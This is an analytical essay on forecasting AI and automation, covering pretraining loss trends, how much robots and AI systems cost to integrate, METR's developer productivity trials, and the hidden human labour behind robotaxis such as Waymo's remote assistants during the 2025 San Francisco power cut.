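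The formula assumes that developers keep using the same training methods and data, so it was not necessarily wrong. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training use computing power 12 times as efficiently, and better model designs 3.7 times as efficiently. Nobody knows whether the same proportions hold for the largest models, but a company that improves both can do better than the formula predicts for a while.

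The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also offers a less exciting explanation for OpenAI's acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Half a year at the new pace equals about three and a half years at the old one, so the jump could largely be a delayed catch-up. In that case, the slow years were the anomaly, and the fast pace will not last. A measurement error is also possible, since OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

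The acceleration therefore does poorly on the third question. If OpenAI's pretraining had gone smoothly in 2024 and 2025, the same progress might have looked fairly steady. The general decline is better supported. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses Anthropic's own curve to show that its loss has also fallen over time.

Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the capabilities of models whose weights anyone can download would still rise about half as fast as they do now if loss stopped improving.

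One measure can also break from its trend while others stay on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR noted on 5 December that two broad indexes of capability had not broken from their trends when the loss did. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output. A sevenfold acceleration in loss is thus poor evidence for a sevenfold acceleration in AI capability.

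### "It must level off soon"

No exponential growth in the physical world lasts forever, so it is safe to say that almost any trend will level off eventually. Predicting that it will level off soon needs as much support as predicting more growth, because a trend can have a ceiling and still be far below it. In the table of curves, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 still had a thirtyfold increase ahead of it after five years.

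Fitting a curve that levels off does not solve the problem. METR says it does not use a logistic curve for time horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and that when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. In the invented figures above, a 3% change in one measurement after five years is enough to turn a ceiling of 1,000 into no ceiling.

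A useful forecast of a slowdown names its cause. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online comment from around the time of GPT-5, attributes the recent acceleration to companies rapidly increasing the scale of reinforcement learning until it matched pretraining. It predicts that the effect would end once the two were level, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. This prediction can be checked. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, about half a year after GPT-5, was early evidence against the acceleration ending early, but its margin of error is too wide to settle the matter.

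*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR looked for causes of a slowdown at Anthropic and found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This weakens the case that the trend will soon level off, though less than it would if outsiders could see the evidence.

Brooks's 2017 essay shows how a sound point can encourage too much caution. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", 30 years in the making, and observed that no law governs how often such events occur. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect a long wait. The paper that led to today's language models had appeared four months before the essay. In January 2018 Brooks did allow for something like this, predicting that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed.

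### Falcon 9

Brooks is usually wary of fast growth in hardware, but he admits that he did not foresee how quickly flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. By the start of 2018 the rocket had flown 46 times in about eight years. Eight years later the total was 582. Brooks calculates this as growth of 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology.

His percentage describes the running total, which can rise even if a company launches no more often than before. At the original pace of about six launches a year, the total would still have grown by 9% a year, to 92. The number of launches in each period is more informative. It rose from 46 in the first eight years to 536 in the next eight, which supports the same conclusion.

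In 2018 a sceptic could have made the iPod argument and asked who would pay for so many launches. SpaceX became its own customer, and about half of all the launches have carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. The company was also already landing and reusing its boosters, although only five launches had used a second-hand booster by 2018. A forecaster who looked for a mechanism that could keep the trend going could have found both the reusable boosters and the plans for the satellites.

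The trend partly depended on that one decision. Without Starlink, and with everything else the same, the total would be about 290, still growth of roughly 26% a year. Falcon 9 launches could also level off without any decline in spaceflight, if SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, takes over carrying the satellites. A forecast of Falcon 9 launches would then have to differ from a forecast of how much SpaceX puts into orbit.

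## Leaving out the cost of fitting a machine into existing work

SpaceX could launch more often partly because it controlled both the rocket and about half of the cargo. Most makers of robots and AI have to sell to customers who already have their own buildings, software and routines. The money and work needed to fit a machine into these is its integration cost, and forecasters often leave it out. They compare the price of a robot with a worker's wages, find the robot is cheaper, and conclude that companies will soon buy it.

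### The work between delivery and use

The table gives typical examples of each part of the work, for a robot arm and for an AI system that answers customers' letters.

| Part | Robot arm in a factory | AI system in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Site changes | Clearing the floor, putting up a fence | Usually none |
| Connection to old equipment and software | Wiring the arm to the conveyor's controller | Linking the system to customer records |
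| Safety or legal approval | A risk assessment | A security and privacy review |
| Data preparation | Measuring parts and recording positions | Correcting records, writing down unwritten rules |
| Retraining | Teaching operators to clear a jam | Teaching staff which answers to check |
| Downtime | Stopping the line during installation | Slower work while staff learn |
| Upkeep | Repairs, and new programs for new products | New tests after every update |

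Fitting a robot into an existing site can go wrong after the buyer has chosen the machine. Installation can take several months, and *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which the site changed during that time. The installers found a pole in the robot's path after they had designed the system.

Safety rules can reduce how much a machine produces. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed nine European robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes for *The State of Industrial Robotics*. A robot that works beside people without a cage typically has to meet a standard that limits its speed and force, and one manufacturer called the result "slow-motion robotics". A cage removes the limit but takes up floor space. A video of an arm working at full speed inside a cage may therefore overstate what the same arm would do next to a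 person.

Maintenance is easy to forget because it comes last. In her George Mason University slides, *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, Missy Cummings gives maintaining an AI system as much weight as creating it.

For people who work in software, the most surprising part of fitting a machine into existing work can be connecting it to old equipment. In his MIT Technology Review essay, Brooks describes the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that controls when factory machines start and stop. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace relays, which are switches worked by an electric coil. In 2017 technicians still programmed these controllers as though they were networks of 24-volt relays, even in new factories, and Tesla was advertising for such technicians at its car plant.

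Many of the cables in these factories run directly from one device to another, so the wiring fixes the order in which things happen. To change that order, consultants spend weeks working out what is there and designing a new arrangement, and then tradespeople rewire it. One large maker of the controllers told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. At that pace, a controller installed in 2017 would have had one upgrade in the nine years since, so equipment on that schedule cannot have changed much. Brooks doesn't say how many factories work this way, and some have surely modernised since.

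### A payback example

A simple way to include integration is to calculate how long a machine takes to pay for itself:

> payback time = (price + integration cost) / (yearly saving − yearly upkeep)

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and would save a factory $60,000 a year in wages. These figures and the other costs in the table are invented.

| What the forecast includes | Cost at the start | Net saving per year | Payback time |
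|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | $50,000 | $60,000 | 10 months |
| Also $100,000 of integration and $10,000 of yearly upkeep | $150,000 | $50,000 | 3 years |
| The same costs, but the robot can do only 70% of the work | $150,000 | $32,000 | 4.7 years |

In the last row, the robot saves 70% of $60,000, or $42,000, and upkeep still costs $10,000. Even that saving may be too high, because it assumes the factory can cut its paid hours by 70%. If a worker has to stay all day to do the other 30% and has nothing else to do, the robot saves no wages.

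Integration costs less per robot when a buyer installs many, so a robot that is a poor investment for a workshop can be a good one for a car plant. Suppose $80,000 of the $100,000 integration cost pays for a design that the factory needs only once, and installing each robot costs $20,000. Ten robots that can do all the work would then cost $780,000 and save $500,000 a year after upkeep, so they would pay for themselves in about 19 months.

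A reader can test a forecast by asking who will do the work of getting the machine into use after delivery, and who will pay for it. If the forecaster has no answer, the forecast probably relies on the 10-month figure.

### What robot buyers pay

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) estimated that worldwide sales of industrial robots came to $16.5 billion in 2018, or about $50 billion with software, accessories and engineering included. For every dollar buyers spent on a robot, they spent about two more on these extras, the same ratio as in the example. These are sales figures, so they probably leave out the time of the buyers' own staff and any lost production.

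One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot, which would lengthen the example's three-year payback to between five and six years. This is one company's answer, and the researchers did not choose the companies at random. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* gives the same range for some projects but takes it from an earlier publication, so it is not a second measurement. A ratio of two is the better starting point for an industry-wide forecast, though the higher ratio is plausible for a small firm that needs a single robot and has to pay for the whole design.

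Most buyers leave this work to integrators, specialist companies that choose, adapt and install the machines. *Integrators and Robot Adoption* (Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2025) used Hungarian tax records of sales between firms and found that 95% of the firms that adopted robots got them through integrators. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers inferred which firms had adopted robots largely from their purchases from integrators, and some of those purchases may have been for something else.

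In Hungary, the number of firms buying from robot integrators in a year grew by 82% between 2015 and 2021, from 1,766 to 3,216, although the number of integrators grew by only 32%, from 234 to 309. A forecaster might expect a shortage of integrators to hold robots back, but if Hungary had one, it did not prevent rapid growth.

### Which tasks are worth automating

Using a machine for a task may not be worthwhile even if the machine can do it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how often computer vision, software that interprets images, is worth using. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that it could help with, and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work about how accurate it would have to be. They then compared the cost of training a system to a given accuracy with the wages it would save.

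For a firm that develops its own system, automation was worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, estimated 23% for a similar question. The earlier study mostly treated a task as either automated or not, while the newer one allows for partial automation, so the two figures do not show that automation became less attractive in those two years.

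The low figure has two main causes. Developing a system costs about the same whether it replaces one hour of work a day or a thousand, so small firms rarely recover the money. Improving a system's accuracy from good to nearly perfect can also cost many times as much as making it good in the first place. The cheapest option is therefore often to have software handle the easy cases and pay people to handle the rest. Li and colleagues expect this division of work to last in many jobs.

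The 11% would be far too low as a forecast for AI in general. It comes from a model of what firms should do, covers only vision, and assumes that each firm pays for development alone. When one supplier sells the same service to every firm that needs it, the worthwhile share rises sharply. The expectation that people will keep the hard cases is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on firms having to pay for each gain in accuracy. They avoid that expense if a general model is already accurate enough when they first try it.

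### The early dip in productivity

Integration can also make a useful technology look like a failure in economic statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this happens with technologies that change much of the economy, such as electricity and computers. Suppose a company has ten employees, and two of them spend a year redesigning its routines around AI. The company produces a fifth less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by a fifth. The new routines are valuable, but they do not appear in the company's accounts as an asset.

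Later the routines raise output, but the statistics show no investment behind the increase, so they overstate productivity growth. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) calculated that counting such hidden investments in computer hardware and software would raise US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level.

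If productivity follows a J-curve, dipping before it climbs, poor figures soon after a technology arrives are weak evidence against the technology. They aren't evidence for it either, because a technology that never raised productivity could produce the same early dip. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a forecast should therefore give a date by which productivity will have started to climb.

There is some evidence from American factories that productivity does rise after an initial fall. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, covering tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. At first, plants that used more AI were less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use, roughly the typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33% lower productivity.

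A second method, designed to isolate the effect of AI, gave a loss of about 44%. This figure applies only to plants that were close to adopting AI, where a lack of skills could decide whether they did. The researchers warn against applying it to digitally advanced companies.

The losses were real, not just an effect of accounting. Plants that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods and bought more robots, which suggests they were rearranging production. Older plants also dropped management practices that had worked well for them, which explains roughly half of their loss.

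Early adopters later grew faster on average. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. But this comparison includes only businesses that survived, so it makes adoption look safer than it was. Only 22.8% of plants reported any use of AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence about how factories absorb a new technology than about how long today's AI will take to produce gains.

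### METR's trial of coding tools

AI coding tools should be among the easiest machines to fit into existing work, because a programmer can install one in minutes. But the programmer still has to explain each task, wait, check the result and correct it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested whether the tools save time once these steps are counted.

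Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in the first half of 2025.

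For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to the following:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning researchers | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers took 19% longer with AI and still believed afterwards that it had saved them a fifth of their time. Because there were only 16 of them, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, such as the projects' size and strict standards, and found evidence for five. Many of these were particular to experienced people working on code they knew well. The paper says that the result does not show that AI is useless elsewhere, and that later models might well speed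 up the same developers.

Developers probably did become faster with AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

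The true gain was probably larger, because developers' enthusiasm for AI had biased the results. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, although METR's lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concluded that its data were only weak evidence of the size of the gain.

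*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. This suggests that developers have some idea where AI helps, but no reanalysis can include the tasks they never submitted.

People reported far bigger gains when METR surveyed them. In the survey, which METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times. METR's first trial was under way that month, and the experienced developers in it felt faster with AI but were slower. The survey respondents may have had different jobs from those developers, and value is not the same as speed,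 but their memories are weak evidence of how much AI helped. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

A forecaster in 2026 who still cites the 19% slowdown as AI's effect on programming is using an outdated result. The more lasting finding is that people can misjudge whether a tool they use every day saves them time, so a company should time a few tasks before planning around its employees' impressions.

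### More code than finished software

Even if every programmer works faster, a company may not finish much more software. Suppose a new feature takes four days to write and six days to plan, review and release. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes eight days instead of ten. If reviewers then need an extra day to check unfamiliar code, it takes nine.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this pattern in records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting coding agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, firms added 30% more lines of code. They did not finish significantly more software tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers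 sent back a larger share of the changes.

Economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found larger gains. They estimated that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, their projects by 50% and their releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* One likely reason is that these figures describe developers who use the tools, while Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that has adopted them. In both studies, the gain shrinks as the work gets closer to the customer. Using lines of code to forecast gains in finished software will therefore give too high a figure, though assuming no gain may give one that is too low.

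### Can AI do the integration itself?

The strongest counterargument is that capable AI agents can now do some of the integration work. An agent that writes and tests programs can link a new system to an old database and draft the documents for a safety review. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks they found. Li and colleagues add that many firms can share the cost of developing one agent.

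None of these studies timed an agent doing integration work, so the size of the saving is still a guess. Chen and Stratton's data also end in March 2026 and don't cover agents released since. Brooks provides one of the few relevant figures. His company's warehouse robots mapped 258,000 square feet in three hours, and he says the software for making such maps automatically has matured only in the last three years. The figure comes from the robots' maker, covers only one step of the set-up, and has no earlier time to compare it with. Still, his account shows that a sceptic about robots also sees some of this work shrinking.

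In the payback example, if half of the $100,000 were software and paperwork, and agents did all of it at no cost, the payback time would fall from three years to two. The other half would still pay for people to clear the floor, install the robot and restart the line. For an AI system in an office, nearly all of the integration may be software and paperwork, so agents could remove much more of the cost. A forecaster who assumes the same delay for both will probably be too optimistic about robots or too pessimistic about office software.

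Better AI in a robot can also create new integration work. General-purpose AI models for robots run on chips called graphics processors. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of such models for factory robots, notes that a high-end graphics processor can use more than twice as much power as a typical robot arm designed to work beside people. The survey also reports that the industry lacks common standards for fitting research software into working factories.

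Humanoid robots are partly an attempt to avoid site changes. Brooks's slides list some of their promised advantages, including the ability to climb stairs and a body thin enough to fit where people do. Suppose avoiding some site changes saves $30,000 of the $100,000 in the example. If the humanoid costs the same as the arm and works as fast, it pays for itself in 2.4 years instead of three. If it does half as much work, it takes six years to pay for itself.

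## The people who keep automatic systems running

Most integration work ends when a machine starts regular operation, but many machines need people for as long as they run. A forecaster who counts the wages saved by a driverless taxi can easily forget the people who guide it, clean it and collect it when it breaks down. Neither Brooks's list of errors nor Mitchell's includes this error, although Brooks has since written about it at length.

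People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a robotaxi company's cars save no labour because the company employs remote staff. Whether the cars save labour depends on what kind of help they need and how much.

### Six kinds of human work

| Work | Example | What goes wrong in a forecast that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Advising a stopped robotaxi to go around a lorry | The cost is too low, and the launch date may be too late, because a company can launch before its software copes with everything |
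| Teleoperation | Moving a home robot's arms from an office | Jobs that have moved elsewhere count as jobs lost |
| On-site repair and cleaning | Closing a car door, plugging in a charger | The cost is too low, and better software hardly reduces it |
| Data labelling | Marking the traffic cones in photographs | The machine takes up new tasks too soon |
| Checking of output | Reviewing code that an AI has written | The time saved is too high |
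| Work passed to customers and bystanders | Firefighters moving a stalled car | The company's saving counts as a saving for everyone |

People do most data labelling before the machine starts work. The program in Brooks's Frisbee example could caption photographs only because people had labelled thousands of others first. A developer can spread the cost of labelling over every later use, so it affects the price less than it affects how soon a machine can take on a new task. Recording a person steering a robot through a 30-second task 300 times takes two and a half hours. Doing the same for a thousand tasks would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person, not counting the time needed to reset the task between recordings.

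Automatic systems need on-site workers for as long as they run. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20, through an app called Honk, for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. These visits would add two cents to the average cost of a ride if one ride in 1,000 needed one, and a dollar if one in 20 did. Other workers plug the cars in and clean them, and the cars would need cleaning even if they never made a driving mistake. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces in the back of a car.

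### Waymo's remote staff

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). About half of the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines (Waymo, letter to Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

When a situation is ambiguous, a Waymo car's software sends a request, and the next free assistant answers it, usually within seconds. The assistants do not watch the cars. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones are to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the advice, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers.

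Waymo's assistants cannot drive a car remotely, except that a specialist team in the United States can move a car that has stopped on a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. The company said in February that it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. It said in its own letter to Markey that, as a last resort, they may drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour once it has slowed to 2 or less.

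A company can hire people on another continent to advise its cars, but it may need to keep remote drivers closer because delays matter more for driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Signals between Waymo's cars and its overseas assistants typically take 250 milliseconds each way, which matters much less for advice.

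An assistant who only gives advice can still cause harm. The senator's report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. One case is not enough to show how often this happens, but it shows that the software cannot be relied on to reject bad advice.

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but its staffing numbers limit how much time staff can spend helping. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides, even if they are never idle. A human driver averaging 20 miles an hour would need 30 minutes to cover the roughly ten miles the fleet drove per ride, including empty trips. Remote assistance therefore took at most about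 6% of the time that drivers would have spent.

The ceiling doesn't cover all the human work. Brooks counts three separate crews behind Waymo's cars: remote assistants, agents who talk to passengers, and gig workers. Waymo says the assistants are a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

The number of helpers who are busy at an average moment is

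> busy helpers = cars × minutes of help per car per hour / 60

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help an hour. On average, about 17 helpers will be busy at any time. If each car needs a minute of help every five minutes, or 12 minutes an hour, 200 helpers will be busy.

A company that put exactly 17 people on duty in the first case would regret it, because requests do not arrive evenly. The standard formula for queues, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives these average waits:

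| Helpers on duty | Average wait for a car |
|---|---|
| 17 | 2 minutes 43 seconds |
| 20 | 6 seconds |
| 25 | Less than half a second |

Three extra helpers almost eliminate the wait. Large fleets also need fewer spare helpers per car. With two helpers for 100 cars, the same ratio as 20 for 1,000, the average wait would be more than two minutes. The staffing of a small pilot can therefore make a service look more expensive than it would be with a large fleet.

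Spare staff on this scale are no protection if something makes all the cars need help at once. Suppose 20 helpers are on duty when every car starts to need one minute of help in every five. Each car then drives for four minutes between requests, and the helpers can release only 20 cars a minute, so no more than about 80 cars can be moving at any time. Another 20 are getting help, and the other 900 are waiting in the road.

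### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

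Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account in January. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

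Several reports give the number of those stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a similar number. But only 829 different Waymo cars were in the area that day, so many must have stopped more than once.

The timing of the requests mattered more than their total. Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark traffic lights. Even if each crossing had required a minute of help, about 11 people could have handled the requests had they been spread evenly over 11 hours. If the requests had all come within one hour, handling them would have taken 117 people, more than the 70 or so Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

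Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Brooks blames a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it expanded. Waymo's remedies suggest that both are partly right. Its managers now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests.

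Hiring more people would not necessarily have cleared the streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Companies can also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

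### When the public does the work

During the power cut, a 911 dispatcher waited on Waymo's hotline for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo says that police and firefighters had to move only two cars themselves, and that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62. Most of the burden on the emergency services came from waiting for Waymo, and the company's accounts do not include that waiting.

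The public also takes over smaller parts of a driver's job, such as waking a passenger who has fallen asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home and woke to find firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

Regulators can make companies take this work back. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi operators to run a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. To meet this limit in a disaster, a company must pay for staff who have little to do on an ordinary day, so a forecast based on average demand will underestimate the cost. Public anger can also slow expansion. KQED reported that San Francisco's mayor wrote to ask for tighter rules after stalled robotaxis blocked streets again during the fireworks on 4 July 2026.

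Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company, whose warehouse robots have no remote operators and, he says, "just work". But he adds that anyone in the warehouse can take hold of a robot and redirect it, so the customer's employees can give the robots any help they need. This is probably cheaper than a remote control centre, but a forecast of what the warehouse will save should still include the time employees spend helping.

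Counting everyone involved can also exaggerate how much work people do. Brooks notes that each delivery by a food robot involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can step in. But a courier delivery also involves a restaurant worker and a customer. The robot replaces the courier's work with a small share of an operator's time and perhaps a walk to the kerb for the customer.

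### When help cancels the saving

The strongest objection to all this is that a machine can need some help and still save a great deal of money. This is correct, and a short calculation shows how much help is too much. The saving disappears when

> cars per helper = hourly cost of a helper / (hourly cost of a driver − other extra costs per car-hour)

Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour and a helper $35, including supervision and equipment. Suppose also that a driverless car adds $15 an hour in sensors, cleaning and retrieval. With these invented figures, the company breaks even when each helper covers 35 / (25 − 15), or 3.5, cars.

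| Cars per helper on duty | Cost per car-hour | Saving per car-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $15.70 | $9.30 |
| 5 | $22.00 | $3.00 |
| 3.5 | $25.00 | None |
| 2 | $32.50 | A loss of $7.50 |

If helpers cost the same as drivers and there were no extra costs, the company would break even at one car per helper. If the extra costs reached $25 an hour, no number of cars per helper would save money.

Waymo had about 43 cars per remote assistant in February 2026. Even if half of those cars were parked or charging, the ratio would be about 21, far above the break-even point in the example. Brooks predicts that the rate of human intervention will determine whether robotaxis are profitable. That would be true of a company with four or five cars per helper, but at 50 cars per helper, doubling the ratio would save only 35 cents an hour per car. Waymo's profits therefore probably depend more on the price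 of its cars and the cost of looking after them.

### One person behind each machine

A fully teleoperated home robot has the worst ratio of operators to robots, because it occupies one person whenever it is working. The humanoid makers plan to use teleoperation in customers' homes. This could put robots there years before they can do housework alone, though remote operators would still be doing the work. A forecaster who assumes that home robots must first be fully autonomous may therefore predict their arrival too late.

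Any saving must come from lower wages or from needing the operator less often. Suppose a cleaner charges $25 for an hour's work, and a robot takes two hours to do the same job with an operator who earns $10 an hour. The operator's pay is $20, which leaves $5 for the robot, its repairs and the maker's profit. If software did the work 80% of the time, and the operator could help other robots meanwhile, the operator's pay for this job would fall to $4. A buyer or investor should ask what share of the working time is under remote control, and whether that share is falling.

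Nate, an American shopping app, is an extreme case of hidden labour. The company told investors that its AI could buy goods from any online shop without human help, except in rare cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines had completed the purchases by hand, while Saniger raised more than $40 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, brought a parallel civil case. These are allegations, not findings by a court.

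If the allegations are right, investors misjudged the costs as well as the technology. They would have expected each extra purchase to cost almost nothing, when it actually took a person's time. Waymo also has remote staff in the Philippines, so having them is not in itself a sign of fraud. The two cases differ in how much human work each ride or purchase takes, and in whether the company tells its investors about that work.

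### Checking what an AI produces

In software, the hidden work is often steering an AI and checking its output. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

The 88% figure counts the changes that still involve a person, not the time the person spends on them, so AI could save more than 12% of the work. Suppose 100 changes used to take an hour each, and 88 of them still need a person. If each of those now takes six minutes, the total falls from 100 hours to about nine. If each takes 45 minutes, it falls only to 66.

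Google DeepMind also said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This suggests that substantial human work remains, although a shortage of computing power could hold back research even if writing the code took no time.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The work that remains also tends to become harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they don't know how to automate. With less practice, the operator's skills fade. When the process starts behaving strangely, the operator has to take over without having followed how it got there.

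Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so operators cannot be relied on to watch a machine all day. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. *The Cult of AI*, a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the same problems in partly automated cars, whose drivers may suddenly have to take control without knowing why.

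The number of requests for help can fall much faster than the work of handling them. Suppose a fleet generates 1,000 requests a week, of which 900 take half a minute each and 100 take ten minutes each, for a total of 1,450 minutes. If better software removes all the half-minute requests, the number of requests falls by 90%, but the work falls by only 31%, to 1,000 minutes. The average request then takes ten minutes instead of about one and a half, and probably needs a more experienced person.

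Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to Waymo's assistants than to a pilot or a driver. The assistants don't have to watch a car that is driving normally, and because they serve thousands of cars, they see problems in a day that a single driver might not meet in years. Waymo also retrains them every six months and uses recordings of real events in its simulations. But Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and serving many cars gives the assistants little practice at handling an event that stops hundreds of cars at once.

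The hard cases do not have to stay with people forever. Lifts once had attendants, but engineers automated the doors and stopping as well as the travel between floors, and now one technician can look after many lifts. Similarly, on a small scale, Waymo's blackout warning removes the need for many of the requests that overwhelmed its staff.

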